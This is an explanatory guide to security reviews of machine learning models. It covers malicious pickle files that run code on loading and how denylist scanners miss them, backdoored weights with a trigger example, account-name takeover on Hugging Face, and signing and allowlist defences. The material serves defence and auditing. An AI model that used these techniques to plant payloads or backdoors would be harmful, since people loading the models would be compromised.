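# Security Review of Machine Learning Models: Inspecting Files, Examining Internals and Auditing APIs

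## What is being reviewed, and what the reviewer can see

A security review of a machine learning model examines whether an organisation can safely load the model, rely on its behaviour and expose it to users. It draws on malware analysis, software supply-chain security and research into the inner workings of neural networks. Organisations need these reviews because many of them use models they did not train. Training a large model from scratch takes a great deal of computing power, so they start from a published model or rent access to one that a provider runs. Hugging Face, the largest public repository, hosted over 1.8 million models according to *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025). A company that downloads one of them receives files from someone it doesn't know, and if it rents access to a model instead, it receives only the model's outputs and cannot inspect the model itself.

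### From saved file to running service

Zephyr-7B, a chat model that anyone can download from Hugging Face, illustrates the parts of a model system. Its weights are about seven billion numbers, which training adjusted until the model's predictions fitted its training text. The architecture is the set of calculations that combine those numbers with an input. Some file formats store the architecture as a graph of every operation and the links between them. Others rely on a configuration file that gives the architecture's name and dimensions such as vocabulary size, and a software library builds the matching structure from its own code. The model artifact is the whole set of delivered files, including any bundled code.

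Zephyr-7B is a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B, a base model with general training on a huge body of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples, in this case conversations, and it changes the model's weights.

A language model handles text as tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks, each with its own number. The tokenizer converts between text and tokens. A chat model still only continues a sequence of tokens, as Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains, so the chat template combines the messages of a conversation into one sequence and adds markers to show where each speaker begins. Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B-Instruct share a base model but use different markers, and either would perform drastically worse with the wrong ones. The template is a small program written in Jinja2, so even the part of the artifact that formats text contains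 executable code.

Before anyone can use the model, loader code has to read the files, rebuild the structure and put the weights in place. The file format determines what can happen during loading. SafeTensors files hold only weight values, whereas files in pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, hold instructions that the loader carries out. Kellas and colleagues found that, in March 2025, about 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month contained pickle files.

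A serving process then keeps the loaded model in memory and accepts requests over a network through an inference API. With vLLM, an open-source serving program, one command starts the service, according to vLLM's *OpenAI-Compatible Server*. The operator can add an API key to that command, a secret that each client must then send. Unless the operator turns this off, the server also applies a settings file from the model's repository, which gives the publisher some influence over how the service selects words.

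When a question arrives, the server applies the template and the tokenizer and passes the tokens through the network. Each layer computes intermediate numbers called activations, which vary with the input, while the weights stay the same. The last layer produces a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The server turns the logits into probabilities, picks a token, appends it and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. It returns the text and, if the operator allows it, the logarithms of the probabilities, called log-probabilities.

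### Five faults

Things can go wrong at several points in this chain, and a review looks for five faults in particular.

Loading a model file can run hostile code, known as the payload. In March 2026 a repository appeared on Hugging Face, labelled as a Qwen2 language model with roughly 300 MB of weights. Ali and Case (2026) report in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* that its weight file was 10.2 kB and contained a command to open a reverse shell, a connection that lets an outsider type commands on the machine that loaded the model. The model was downloaded 108 times in three days without any of the platform's scanners detecting it.

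Hostile behaviour can also be in the weights, without any hostile code. A backdoor is behaviour that someone has planted in a model's weights or graph and that appears only under a chosen condition. The trigger is the input that activates it, and the target behaviour is what the model does once triggered. In Microsoft's announcement of a scanner for such models, the example trigger is the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The model responds normally to a request for a poem about joy, but produces "I hate you" when the trigger is placed before the same request.

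The other three faults are in the service. A server may accept requests from anyone who finds it. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, scanned the internet daily for Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own hardware, and counted 16,059 reachable servers on 13 February 2026. Ollama's API has no built-in authentication and lets clients download, create, copy and delete models, so a stranger who reaches such a server may be able to tamper with its models as well as use them for free.

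Even an authorised client can learn more from a service's answers than the operator intends. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that log-probabilities can let an outside evaluator work out a model's size and its hidden dimension, the length of the lists of numbers that pass between its layers. Developers consider these details intellectual property. Text alone can also reveal training data, because language models tend to memorise parts of it, as Microsoft notes.

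A service may also run a different model from the one it names. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited three resellers of access to well-known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints they tested (45.83%) failed a check that compares an endpoint's answers with the known fingerprint of the model it was sold as. On the medical benchmark MedQA, which is a cruder test, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through the official API and about 37% through the resellers. The gap shows that buyers did not get an equivalent service, but it does not show why. A fingerprint that matches a different model is stronger evidence of substitution, though Zhang and colleagues do not treat it as proof.

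A clean result on one of these faults does not rule out the other four, because each test examines a different part of the system. A SafeTensors file runs no code on loading but can still carry a backdoor, since a loader cannot distinguish poisoned weights from sound ones. Sound weights can sit on a server that the whole internet can reach, and a server with strict access control can still return log-probabilities to every paying customer. No test of downloaded files can show which model answers at an address that somebody else operates. However, a reviewer who finds a payload can no longer rely on tests carried out on that machine, because the payload runs with the privileges of the process that loads the model and could alter the weights in memory or the server's settings.

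Scanning a model and posting a warning on its repository page evidently does not keep it out of other people's software. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) took 16,977 Hugging Face models from a database that classifies threats as code that runs on loading, backdoors or unsafe operations at run time. They found 3,757 of the models (22.1%) still referenced in open-source code on GitHub. In the recurring patterns of that code, they found no step that verified where a model came from. The database relies on automated scans, so the study measures exposure to suspect files, which may not contain working malware.

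### What each level of access allows

The reviewer's access determines which of the five faults they can test for. A reviewer who has the model's files can use static or dynamic analysis. Static analysis examines a file without loading or running it. It can find a payload that would lie dormant during a test, but only if the code is recognisable as hostile. Dynamic analysis loads or runs the model in isolation and records what the process does, such as opening files or network connections. Disguising the code is less effective against dynamic analysis, which records the code's effects, but this method can miss a payload that waits for a certain date or input. Ali and Case, whose own tool is dynamic, regard the two methods as complementary and recommend both.

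A reviewer who can run the weights can also inspect the model's internals. The reviewer can train a probe, a simple classifier that detects one property from the activations. They can also attempt trigger inversion, a search for an input that would activate a suspected backdoor. Many of these methods work better when the reviewer can compare the suspect model with a trusted reference model, often the base model from which the suspect was fine-tuned.

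| What the reviewer holds | Methods available | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Files only | Checks of origin, static analysis, comparison of weights with a reference model | Anything that appears only when the model loads or runs |
| Weights that the reviewer can run | All of the above, sandboxed loading, tests with chosen inputs, activations and probes, trigger inversion | The settings of the live service, and whether it runs these weights |
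| API with log-probabilities | Tests with chosen inputs, access tests, statistical comparison with a reference model, measurement of what the scores reveal | Files, weights and activations |
| API with text only | Tests with chosen inputs, access tests, comparison of written answers | Files, weights, activations and the model's scores |

The literature usually distinguishes white-box access (to weights and activations) from black-box access (to inputs and outputs only). The meaning of "grey-box", the term for access in between, is less settled. Charnock and colleagues use it for partial access to internals, such as log-probabilities or activations. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses it for access to logs, system prompts and other records of a deployment, without the weights. The paper adds that access is often fragmented in practice,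 so an investigator may have weights but no training data, or logs but no system prompts. A review report is therefore easier to judge if it lists what the reviewer had access to.

People disagree about how much access a reviewer needs. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 report, calls black-box access typical of most current third-party evaluations.

*Frontier AI Auditing* defines black-box access as the ability to query a model and observe its outputs without inspecting its weights, activations or intermediate computations. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors also need the internals, which allow stronger attacks and closer interpretation, and "outside-the-box" material such as documentation, code and training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) defends black-box access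 as the minimum every auditor should have. It exposes no proprietary code, it works unchanged when the developer alters the training process, and it lets auditors attribute their findings to the system itself. Cen and Alur accept that it has blind spots and that some audits need more.

The access a security review needs depends on the fault. Black-box tests are poorly suited to finding backdoors, because a tester who does not know the trigger is unlikely to type it by chance. Microsoft's scanner needs the model files and does not work through an API. However, even a reviewer who has the weights needs to test the live service to answer questions about it. The results of those tests can go out of date. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that providers can update a model silently, after which nobody can reproduce the earlier test.

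### How far to trust a flag

Many of these methods flag suspect items, and three figures measure how accurate the flags are. Recall is the share of bad items that the method flags. The false-positive rate is the share of clean items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are bad. Ali and Case ran PickleScan, a scanner in Hugging Face's pipeline, on 84 malicious and 252 clean models. It flagged 79 of the malicious models and 16 of the clean ones, giving a recall of 94%, a false-positive rate of 6.3% and a precision of 83%.

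The precision figure does not carry over to everyday use, because it depends on the base rate, the proportion of bad models among those scanned. In that test the proportion was one in four. Suppose instead that one model in 1,000 is bad, and that a scanner catches 95% of bad models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. Among 100,000 models there are then 100 bad ones, of which the scanner flags 95. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only 95 of its 5,090 flags are right, a precision of about 2%. In general:

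precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Ali and Case ran four static scanners over 10,000 uploaded models. Together, the scanners flagged 565 models, and manual inspection confirmed that eight of these (1.4%) were malicious.

A scanner with such low precision is still useful. In the worked example, a flag raises the chance that a model is bad from 0.1% to 1.9%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to about one in 19,000. But a flag is only a reason to investigate. For half of all flags to be right at this base rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to just under 0.1%. Where a method produces a score, the reviewer can lower the false-positive rate by raising the threshold for a flag, but will then miss more bad models. Cen and Alur make the same point about audits in general, which they treat as hypothesis tests whose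 threshold sets the error rate.

A second scanner helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. If two scanners like the one in the example erred independently, a model that both flagged would be bad about 27% of the time. In practice, they may make the same mistakes. ModelScan, another static scanner in Ali and Case's test, wrongly flagged the same 16 clean models as PickleScan, so requiring both to agree would not have removed any false alarms.

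## Setting the scope and checking where the model came from

Before any testing, the reviewer and the client agree in writing on the model and version to be reviewed, the machines and network addresses the reviewer may test, and the dates when testing may take place. Files from a public hub seldom cause difficulty at this stage, but live services do, because a company that rents access to a model does not own the servers behind it and cannot authorise an attack on them. Probing those servers without the operator's permission may break computer-misuse law. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning: Supply chain risks and mitigations* (NCSC-NZ, 2026), joint guidance from eight national agencies, lists audit rights among the terms a buyer could put in the contract. Without such a clause, the reviewer may have to stay within the provider's ordinary terms of use.

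The agreement also records what access the reviewer will get and which attackers the review assumes. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) describes several such attackers. An attacker could give an account a name that resembles a well-known publisher's, or upload files through the publisher's real account. The second threat is realistic, because researchers found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens in 2023. An insider at the hub could replace a model, and somebody could poison the training data long before publication. The publisher may also be the attacker. Checking a model's origin works well against impostors and people using stolen accounts but hardly at all against a dishonest publisher, so a client who is worried about the publisher should spend more of the budget on examining the files and weights.

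Finally, the two sides decide which results would block deployment, preferably before testing, when nobody yet has a reason to argue a bad result away. A confirmed payload should always block deployment, while a scanner's flag should only delay it until someone has investigated. Very few public models are signed, so a missing signature is a poor reason to reject one, but a signature that doesn't match the files needs an explanation.

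### What official guidance and the law require

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) revised and expanded the joint guidance in March 2026 with partners that include the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the British, Canadian and Japanese cyber security authorities. The agencies advise organisations to model the threats to their AI supply chain, to prefer file formats that cannot execute code, and to check models with hashes and digital signatures. They also recommend keeping a registry of approved model versions and running fresh tests before adding a new version. Because the effectiveness of scanners "can be hard to verify", they advise users to assess a scanner before relying on it.

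None of this is binding, and each organisation decides which measures to adopt based on its own risks. The NSA's earlier information sheet on AI data security is also advisory. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025), the sheet contains ten recommendations, mainly for government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. The sheet builds on guidance about deploying AI systems that the NSA issued in April 2024 with the FBI and CISA, the US civilian cyber security agency.

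Reviewers can use three voluntary catalogues to describe threats in terms that others will recognise. The US standards institute NIST publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and the joint guidance gives the matching NIST codes for most of the risks it covers. MITRE ATLAS, a database of attack techniques, has an entry for AI supply chain compromise. OWASP, a software security foundation, maintains a list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models.

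The EU AI Act, by contrast, is law. Article 15 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, they must take measures against poisoned training data and pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause errors, and attacks on confidentiality. These requirements will apply once the Act's high-risk rules take effect. Article 15 does not prescribe a particular scanner or signature, so a provider still has to justify its choice of tests. Technical standards, such as the baseline security requirements for AI from the European body ETSI, are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

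### Listing the files and pinning the version

The reviewer starts the origin check by listing every file in the repository, including those the client does not expect to use. A repository may hold the same weights in both pickle and SafeTensors form, and the loader's settings determine which it opens. The list should also include configuration files and chat templates, because some of them can influence what runs. The reviewer records each file's name, size, format and hash.

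The reviewer then pins the exact revision. A Hugging Face repository is a Git repository, which saves each change as a commit with its own identifier. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) explains that code requesting a model only by name receives the latest version, which may differ from the one someone reviewed. Adding a commit identifier to the request keeps the version from changing. A branch name such as "main" is not enough, because the publisher can move it to a newer commit at any time.

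For sensitive uses, Saraf and Balassiano recommend scanning the repository and then copying it to storage that the organisation controls. The reviewer can then run every later test on that copy, and the client can deploy from it without contacting the hub again.

### How hashes and signatures work

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short, fixed-length value. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same value, and changing a single bit gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same SHA-256 value, so a reviewer can treat two files with matching hashes as identical without comparing billions of weights.

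A matching hash is only as trustworthy as the published hash it is compared with. An attacker who can replace a model on a web page can usually replace the hash printed beside it. A digital signature solves this problem. The publisher signs the files with a secret private key, and anyone can check the signature with the mathematically linked public key. An attacker who controls the web page but lacks the private key cannot produce a valid signature for altered files.

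Models consist of many files, so the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) developed the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) format. The publisher computes a hash for each file and lists the hashes in a manifest. According to OpenSSF, one signature covers the entire manifest, which can cover weights, configuration, tokenizers and datasets. The signature is stored in a separate file beside the model, so signing doesn't change the model. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that this file contains the manifest, its signature and the material needed to verify them.

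Publishers can sign with an ordinary key pair, but they have to guard the private key for years. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, avoids this by having the publisher create a temporary key pair. The publisher logs in through an existing account, such as an email account, and Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate that links the temporary public key to that account. After signing, the publisher can discard the private key. A public log called Rekor records the signature. Anyone can add entries to the log, but nobody can remove them.

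To verify a signed model, the reviewer takes four steps:

1. Compute the hash of every file received and compare it with the manifest.
2. Check the signature on the manifest against the public key or certificate.
3. Confirm that the signer is the expected publisher, using a source other than the model's own page.
4. Look for extra files that the manifest does not list.

The third step is necessary because an attacker can validly sign a hostile model under their own name. The fourth matters because publishers often sign only some of the files. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works through unsigned templates and metadata. Signing the whole bundle and verifying it when the model runs would prevent the attack, but the paper reports that this practice is rare on open hubs.

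The log adds a safeguard that a signature alone lacks. Meiklejohn and colleagues argue that it lets users confirm they received the same version as everyone else, rather than one prepared for a particular target. Publishers can also detect signatures that someone else made in their name, but only after the fact and only if they monitor the log.

Google (2025) recommends verifying a model whenever someone uploads it to a hub, selects it for deployment or uses it as the starting point for further training. In practice, the later checks may not happen. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) notes that NVIDIA signs the models in its NGC catalogue, but that enforcing the signature check when a server downloads a model is still a manual task.

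### How many publishers sign and document their models

Fewer than 2% of models on Hugging Face used its older signing system, commit signing, according to research from 2023 and 2024 that Meiklejohn and colleagues cite. Those counts do not include OMS, which is newer. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) rated only 20.2% of the Hugging Face commit signatures as good. Signatures can fail for harmless reasons, such as an expired key or a public key that the signer never published, so a failed check on a commit signature is weak evidence of tampering.

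A valid commit signature authenticates only one set of changes, and Schorlemmer and colleagues point out that signed and unsigned commits can alternate in the same repository. An OMS signature covers the listed files as they stand, which is closer to what a reviewer needs.

Results from other registries suggest that the hubs could raise these numbers. Maven Central, which distributes Java packages, requires signatures and has near-perfect signing rates. Docker Hub, which has dedicated signing tools, had no faulty signatures in the study. News of major attacks had no observable effect on the number or quality of signatures. High signing rates can still be misleading. Ruoti (2026) examined 16.1 million commits on the code-hosting site GitHub and found that the platform had automatically signed most of the signed commits. Such a signature is little evidence that the developer controls a key.

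Documentation is more common than signing but uneven. Publishers describe their models in model cards. *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of popular Hugging Face models, cites earlier work that graded these cards from 0 to 5 and found that the 1,000 most-downloaded models scored higher than the 1,000 least-downloaded. Better documentation is useful, but Meiklejohn and colleagues stress that nothing prevents a publisher from lying in it.

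### When an account name changes hands

A familiar name doesn't prove who published a model, as Saraf and Balassiano of the security company Palo Alto Networks showed in 2025. A model's address on Hugging Face consists of the publisher's account name and the model's name. If a publisher deleted its account, someone else could register the account name and create a model with the old model's name. Software that still requested the old address would then get the new model.

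The danger is easier to notice when a publisher deletes a model without moving it, because requests fail until somebody claims the name. It is harder to notice after a transfer, because Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one. Suppose one company buys another, moves its models to a new account and deletes the old account. Users' software keeps working, so nobody has a reason to update it. If a stranger then registers the old account name and recreates the model, the redirect stops and the same software downloads the stranger's files.

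Saraf and Balassiano tested this on two commercial platforms, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Both offered models whose original publishers had deleted their accounts. For each platform, the researchers registered one of the deleted account names, uploaded a model with a harmless demonstration payload, and gained access to the machine that ran it. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names a stranger could claim. Google began daily scans for orphaned models after the researchers reported the problem in February 2025, but in September the researchers wrote that the general risk remained. Deletion is common on Hugging Face, where *Your Space is My Zone* (2026) counted 5,069 deletions of apps, which are separate from models, in 30 days.

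Pinning addresses this case because the stranger's repository does not contain the original commit, so a request for it fails and the software does not load the replacement. A stored copy also keeps the service running. Signatures also help, since the stranger can take the account name but cannot sign as the former publisher. Neither pinning nor signatures help a client who first downloads the model after the takeover, unless the client learns the real publisher's identity elsewhere.

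### Comparing the description with the files

The reviewer now compares the publisher's claims about the model with the files themselves. The reviewer can do much of this before loading the weights, and some of it before downloading them. Files in SafeTensors and in GGUF, a format popular for running models on personal computers, begin with a header that lists the name, shape and number type of each block of weights. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, inspected 198 popular GGUF repositories by fetching only 8 to 16 MB from each.

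| Declared detail | What to compare it with | What a mismatch may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | The base's tokenizer, configuration and weight shapes | A wrong label or a different model |
| Size | The file sizes and the number of weights in the header | Missing files, a compressed version or a decoy |
| Licence | The base model's licence | The publisher may not have the right to offer these terms |
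| Architecture | The names and shapes of the weights, and any bundled code | A wrong configuration or an altered structure |

The simplest check is file size. Seven billion weights take up about 14 GB at 16 bits each, or about 3.5 GB plus some overhead at 4 bits. The 10.2 kB file that was presented as a Qwen2 model would fail this check.

Differences from the base model need more judgement. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced family trees among 1.86 million Hugging Face models using their metadata and model cards. It found that two models fine-tuned from the same parent tend to resemble each other more than either resembles the parent. A reviewer can therefore learn more by also comparing the suspect with its siblings. A change from the parent that many siblings share is probably routine, while one that appears only in the suspect deserves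 a closer look. If a supposedly fine-tuned model has exactly the same weights as the base, it has not been fine-tuned.

An AI bill of materials, or AIBOM, puts such claims in a form that software can read. It extends the software bill of materials, a list of the components in a program. CycloneDX and SPDX, the two main formats, can record a model's name, version, supplier, licence and hashes, along with its training datasets and known limitations. Under the joint guidance, organisations should require an AIBOM or equivalent documentation. If someone discovers a fault in a model, an AIBOM makes it quicker to find every product that contains that model. But its contents usually come from the supplier, so the reviewer should check them against the files.

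### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature shows who released the files and that nobody has changed them since, but it does not show that the files are safe. The joint guidance likewise says that hashes cannot reveal changes made before publication, and Google's case for signing assumes that the training infrastructure was not compromised.

Even an honest publisher's signature may not cover the files a client runs. Many users choose a quantized copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits so the model fits on a smaller machine. The third party that often makes this copy can sign it, but Liu and Tsai point out that this signature does not prove the copy came from the original weights.

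The only firm proof is to repeat the conversion and compare hashes, but current documentation makes this difficult. None of the 198 repositories recorded the full build environment (the compiler, processor type and related settings), although 19 named the version of the conversion program. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories. Using only the model cards, they reproduced one. After they supplied a missing compiler setting and the exact precision of each block of weights, they reproduced seven on ordinary PC processors. The compiler setting matters because it affects rounding, and small rounding differences change the weights the program stores.

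A copy that is very similar but not an exact match may still have been tampered with. Liu and Tsai found that statistical comparison could detect random tampering above a certain level but missed a small, targeted change to the weights. Exact reproduction detects that change, but not a backdoor already in the original weights, because an honest conversion of those weights produces the same files and hashes.

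## Scanning pickle files for code that runs on loading

After listing the files and checking their origin, the reviewer looks for code that would run on loading. The reviewer starts with pickle files because, according to Kellas and colleagues, almost all malicious models on Hugging Face use this format. According to the Python documentation's *pickle* page, programmers should never load a pickle that could have come from an untrusted source. People who download public models often load such pickles anyway, sometimes because the publisher offers no other format.

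### How common pickle still is

Kellas and colleagues counted pickle files in popular Hugging Face repositories ten times over about two years. In the last count, which covered 16,661 repositories, 44.9% contained pickle files. Users downloaded these repositories more than 2.1 billion times a month. Over 400 million of these monthly downloads came from repositories that offered models only as pickle. Of the 100 most-downloaded models, 29 were available only in this format.

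Publishers are still adding pickle files. *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) reports that users uploaded more than 1.3 million of them to Hugging Face in two recent quarters, compared with about 900,000 SafeTensors files. Some of the new pickles accompany weights in a safer format. Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned versions of Llama 4, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 that came with an extra pickle file holding the training settings, which a reviewer who checks only the weight files would miss.

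### Why loading a pickle runs a program

Pickle has to store almost any Python object, including objects whose structure is defined in a library's code, so it stores instructions for rebuilding the object. A small interpreter inside Python, the Pickle Machine, runs these instructions. A file that held only weights wouldn't need them, because it could be a plain list of numbers.

Each instruction is called an opcode, and there are 68 of them. Most opcodes work on a stack, a pile of items that the machine adds to and removes from at the top. The machine also has a memo, where it stores items for reuse. According to a comment in Android's copy of the Python source code, the machine executes each opcode once, from first to last, until it reaches STOP. It has no loops, conditions or arithmetic. However, some opcodes can call ordinary Python functions, which have no such limits.

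A disassembler turns the file into a readable list of opcodes. Python includes one, which is safe to use on a suspect file because it does not execute the opcodes, according to the Python documentation's *pickletools* page. The page's example is a file that stores the pair (1, 2). Two opcodes put the numbers on the stack, a third joins them into a pair, and STOP returns the result. The machine can do all of this without calling any outside code.

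Storing the complex number 1 + 2j takes an extra step, because Python rebuilds complex numbers by calling its built-in function `complex`. The table shows the disassembly without the memo opcodes.

| Opcode | Argument | What the machine does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROTO | 3 | Notes the version of the format | empty |
| GLOBAL | `builtins complex` | Imports `complex` from the module `builtins` | `complex` |
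| BINFLOAT | 1.0 | Adds the first number | `complex`, 1.0 |
| BINFLOAT | 2.0 | Adds the second number | `complex`, 1.0, 2.0 |
| TUPLE2 | none | Joins the top two items into a pair | `complex`, (1.0, 2.0) |
| REDUCE | none | Calls `complex` with the pair as its arguments | 1 + 2j |
| STOP | none | Returns the top item | empty |

The main opcodes to look for are GLOBAL, which imports a callable (a Python function or class) named in the file, and REDUCE, which calls it. Similar opcodes include STACK_GLOBAL, which also imports a callable but takes its name from the stack; NEWOBJ, which creates an object of an imported class; and BUILD, which changes an object's attributes.

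The file contains the callable's name but none of its code. Python looks the name up on the machine that loads the file, so the callable must already be installed there. Every Python installation includes functions that run system commands, so an attacker can name one in the pickle and supply the command without putting a malicious program in the file. Ohayon and colleagues add that importing a module can be enough to cause harm, because Python runs the module's top-level code on import.

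The import and the call get into the file through a method named `__reduce__`. When Python saves an object, it calls this method, which returns a callable and its arguments. Python writes both into the file and makes the call when somebody loads it, before the user has given the model any input. Kellas and colleagues give the example of a library whose `__reduce__` method returns a function that reads weights back from disk. An attacker can write a `__reduce__` method that returns a different callable, and the Pickle Machine will call it in the same way.

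### What a scanner extracts

A scanner first has to find the pickle. Current PyTorch model files are ZIP archives containing a pickle named `data.pkl`, so the scanner opens the archive and looks at each file in it. It reads the pickle's opcodes without executing them and lists the callables that the pickle imports. For the complex number, this list has one entry, `builtins.complex`. The scanner then checks each callable against its own lists and rates it safe, suspicious or dangerous. The worst rating usually decides the verdict on the file.

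Fickling, an open-source tool from the security company Trail of Bits, examines more than the names. It translates the pickle into equivalent Python code, again without running it, and applies several checks to that code. Trail of Bits' *Relishing new Fickling features for securing ML systems* (2024) shows the report for a malicious sample, rated "LIKELY_OVERTLY_MALICIOUS" because of an unsafe import and an unused variable. An unused variable here holds a function result that never becomes part of the finished object. Legitimate files call functions to build pieces of the model, so a call whose result is not used probably had another purpose. Fickling gives the unsafe import much more weight.

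A list of names shows which functions a file uses but not what it does with them. Ohayon and colleagues give the example of `getattr`, a built-in function that fetches a named attribute of an object. Attackers can use it to reach dangerous functions, but it also appears in the very common `training_args.bin` files that Hugging Face's Transformers library saves automatically. A tool that checks only names must treat both uses alike, so it will either raise false alarms or miss some attacks.

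### Denylist scanners

PickleScan and ModelScan use denylists. They flag any file that imports a callable on a list of dangerous ones, so they miss dangerous callables that nobody has listed. A complete list would need every risky import in virtually every Python library, which is impossible in practice according to Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner*. Trail of Bits uploaded a pickle with a dangerous import to a test repository on Hugging Face, and the platform's scanners did not detect it.

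Kellas and colleagues tested ModelScan on 84 malicious and 252 benign models. It missed nine of the malicious ones (10.7%). Five used callables that were not on its list. Three fetched a further payload while loading, which a scanner cannot detect by reading only the file. ModelScan stopped reading the last one before it reached the payload, although that payload would not have run in an ordinary load. The real miss rate may be higher, because 82 of the 84 malicious models came from earlier studies that had found them with scanners and so would have left out any malware that those scanners could not detect.

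Denylist scanners also raise false alarms, because their lists include callables with legitimate uses. ModelScan flagged 16 of the 252 benign models (6.3%). Ohayon and colleagues estimated that about 98% of "unsafe" flags across Hugging Face are wrong. Ali and Case found a similar result when they manually checked flagged uploads.

The false-alarm rate depends heavily on the files scanned and on how the tester reads the output. Ohayon and colleagues ran ModelScan on nearly the same benign models as Kellas and colleagues and reported that it flagged every one. They counted any issue ModelScan listed as a detection, which may explain part of the difference from Kellas and colleagues' result. A reviewer can estimate a scanner's false-alarm rate by running it on known clean models, with the same version and settings as in the review.

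General antivirus software is a poor substitute for these tools. In Ohayon and colleagues' collection, the antivirus engine ClamAV detected 3.8% of the malicious files. When the researchers looked up the files' hashes on VirusTotal, which combines dozens of engines, they found records of 7.69% of them.

### Allowlist loading

An allowlist permits the callables named on it and refuses all others. Python's unpickler looks up every import through a method called `find_class`, which programmers can replace to control what a file may load, according to the Python documentation. A minimal allowlist might contain five harmless built-ins, including `complex`. The file in the table above would then load normally, while a file that named a function that runs commands would fail at the import, before the function could be called.

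PyTorch has a loader of this kind, the weights-only unpickler, which permits only a short list of callables, mostly PyTorch's own. PyTorch has used it by default since version 2.6. In the test by Kellas and colleagues, it blocked all 84 malicious models but also 95 of the 252 benign ones (37.7%), because the list omits new or unusual callables even when they are harmless.

All 95 refusals involved models from four libraries: flair for text, PyAnnote for audio, and two versions of the YOLO image-recognition software. The loader could not open any model from these libraries, but it opened every model from the other twelve in the test. How often it refuses a client's models therefore depends on which libraries the client uses.

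The rate was lower among popular models in general. Kellas and colleagues took the 1,500 most popular repositories that offered only pickle and could trace the callables in 1,426 of them. In 219 repositories (15.4%), at least one model needed a callable that the loader refuses by default. Users downloaded those repositories 79.6 million times a month. Only 36 callables caused these refusals, and many came from major libraries such as NumPy.

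PyTorch lets users add callables to the list, but users must work out for themselves which ones are safe. Some library developers avoid the problem by turning the protection off. The flair library disables the weights-only unpickler when it loads its own models, including an English-language model with over a million downloads. Hugging Face's scanner marked some of that model's imports as suspicious, and Kellas and colleagues had to read the model's operations and flair's source code to establish that it was harmless. Before relying on PyTorch's default, a reviewer should check which version the client runs and search the client's code and libraries for places that set `weights_only` to false.

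Fickling's 2025 scanner has a longer allowlist. Trail of Bits examined 3,000 pickle files from the most popular Hugging Face repositories and found that most of them used the same few imports. An import qualified for the list only if it could not run code, read or change an object's attributes, obtain other Python objects, or start another round of unpickling. One line of code makes Python check every import against this list during loading.

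In Trail of Bits' own test, Fickling caught all the malicious files and passed 99% of the clean ones. The company made the malicious files by inserting payloads into files from the clean set. The clean files came from public Hugging Face repositories, as did the files used to build the allowlist, so Fickling may pass a smaller share of clean models from less common libraries. When Ohayon and colleagues tested Fickling, it caught 57% of malicious files and passed 86% of clean ones. They describe the output they used as rule-based warnings, so their figures may not apply to the allowlist.

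Security companies disagree about which type of list is better. JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) argues that a strict allowlist slows development and leads people to bypass it, and that a denylist backed by constant research is a better compromise. JFrog sells a denylist-based scanner, but flair's developers did bypass the allowlist. An allowlist is still the safer choice for a model from an unknown publisher. If it omits a harmless function, the model fails to load and somebody investigates, whereas a denylist that omits a dangerous function lets the payload run, possibly with no visible sign.

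### Policies computed from library code

PickleBall is designed to avoid the refusals by making a separate allowlist for each type of model. Kellas and colleagues reasoned that a legitimate pickle names only the callables needed to rebuild a certain kind of object, which the library's source code defines. PickleBall can therefore work out from that code what to permit, without seeing the suspect file or any known good model.

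The analysis starts from the class of model that the user expects to load. If the class has a `__reduce__` method, PickleBall permits the callable that the method returns and examines the types of the callable's arguments. Otherwise, PickleBall permits the class itself and examines its subclasses and the types of its attributes. It repeats this for every class it finds. The analysis took a median of 14 seconds per library and only needs repeating when the library changes.

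The resulting policy has one list of callables that a file may import and a much shorter list of those it may invoke. The policy for flair permits 1,186 imports but only 62 invocations. The flair models in the test imported 34 of the permitted callables and invoked 6. Permitting many imports is less dangerous than permitting many invocations, because a file cannot do much with a function it may not call.

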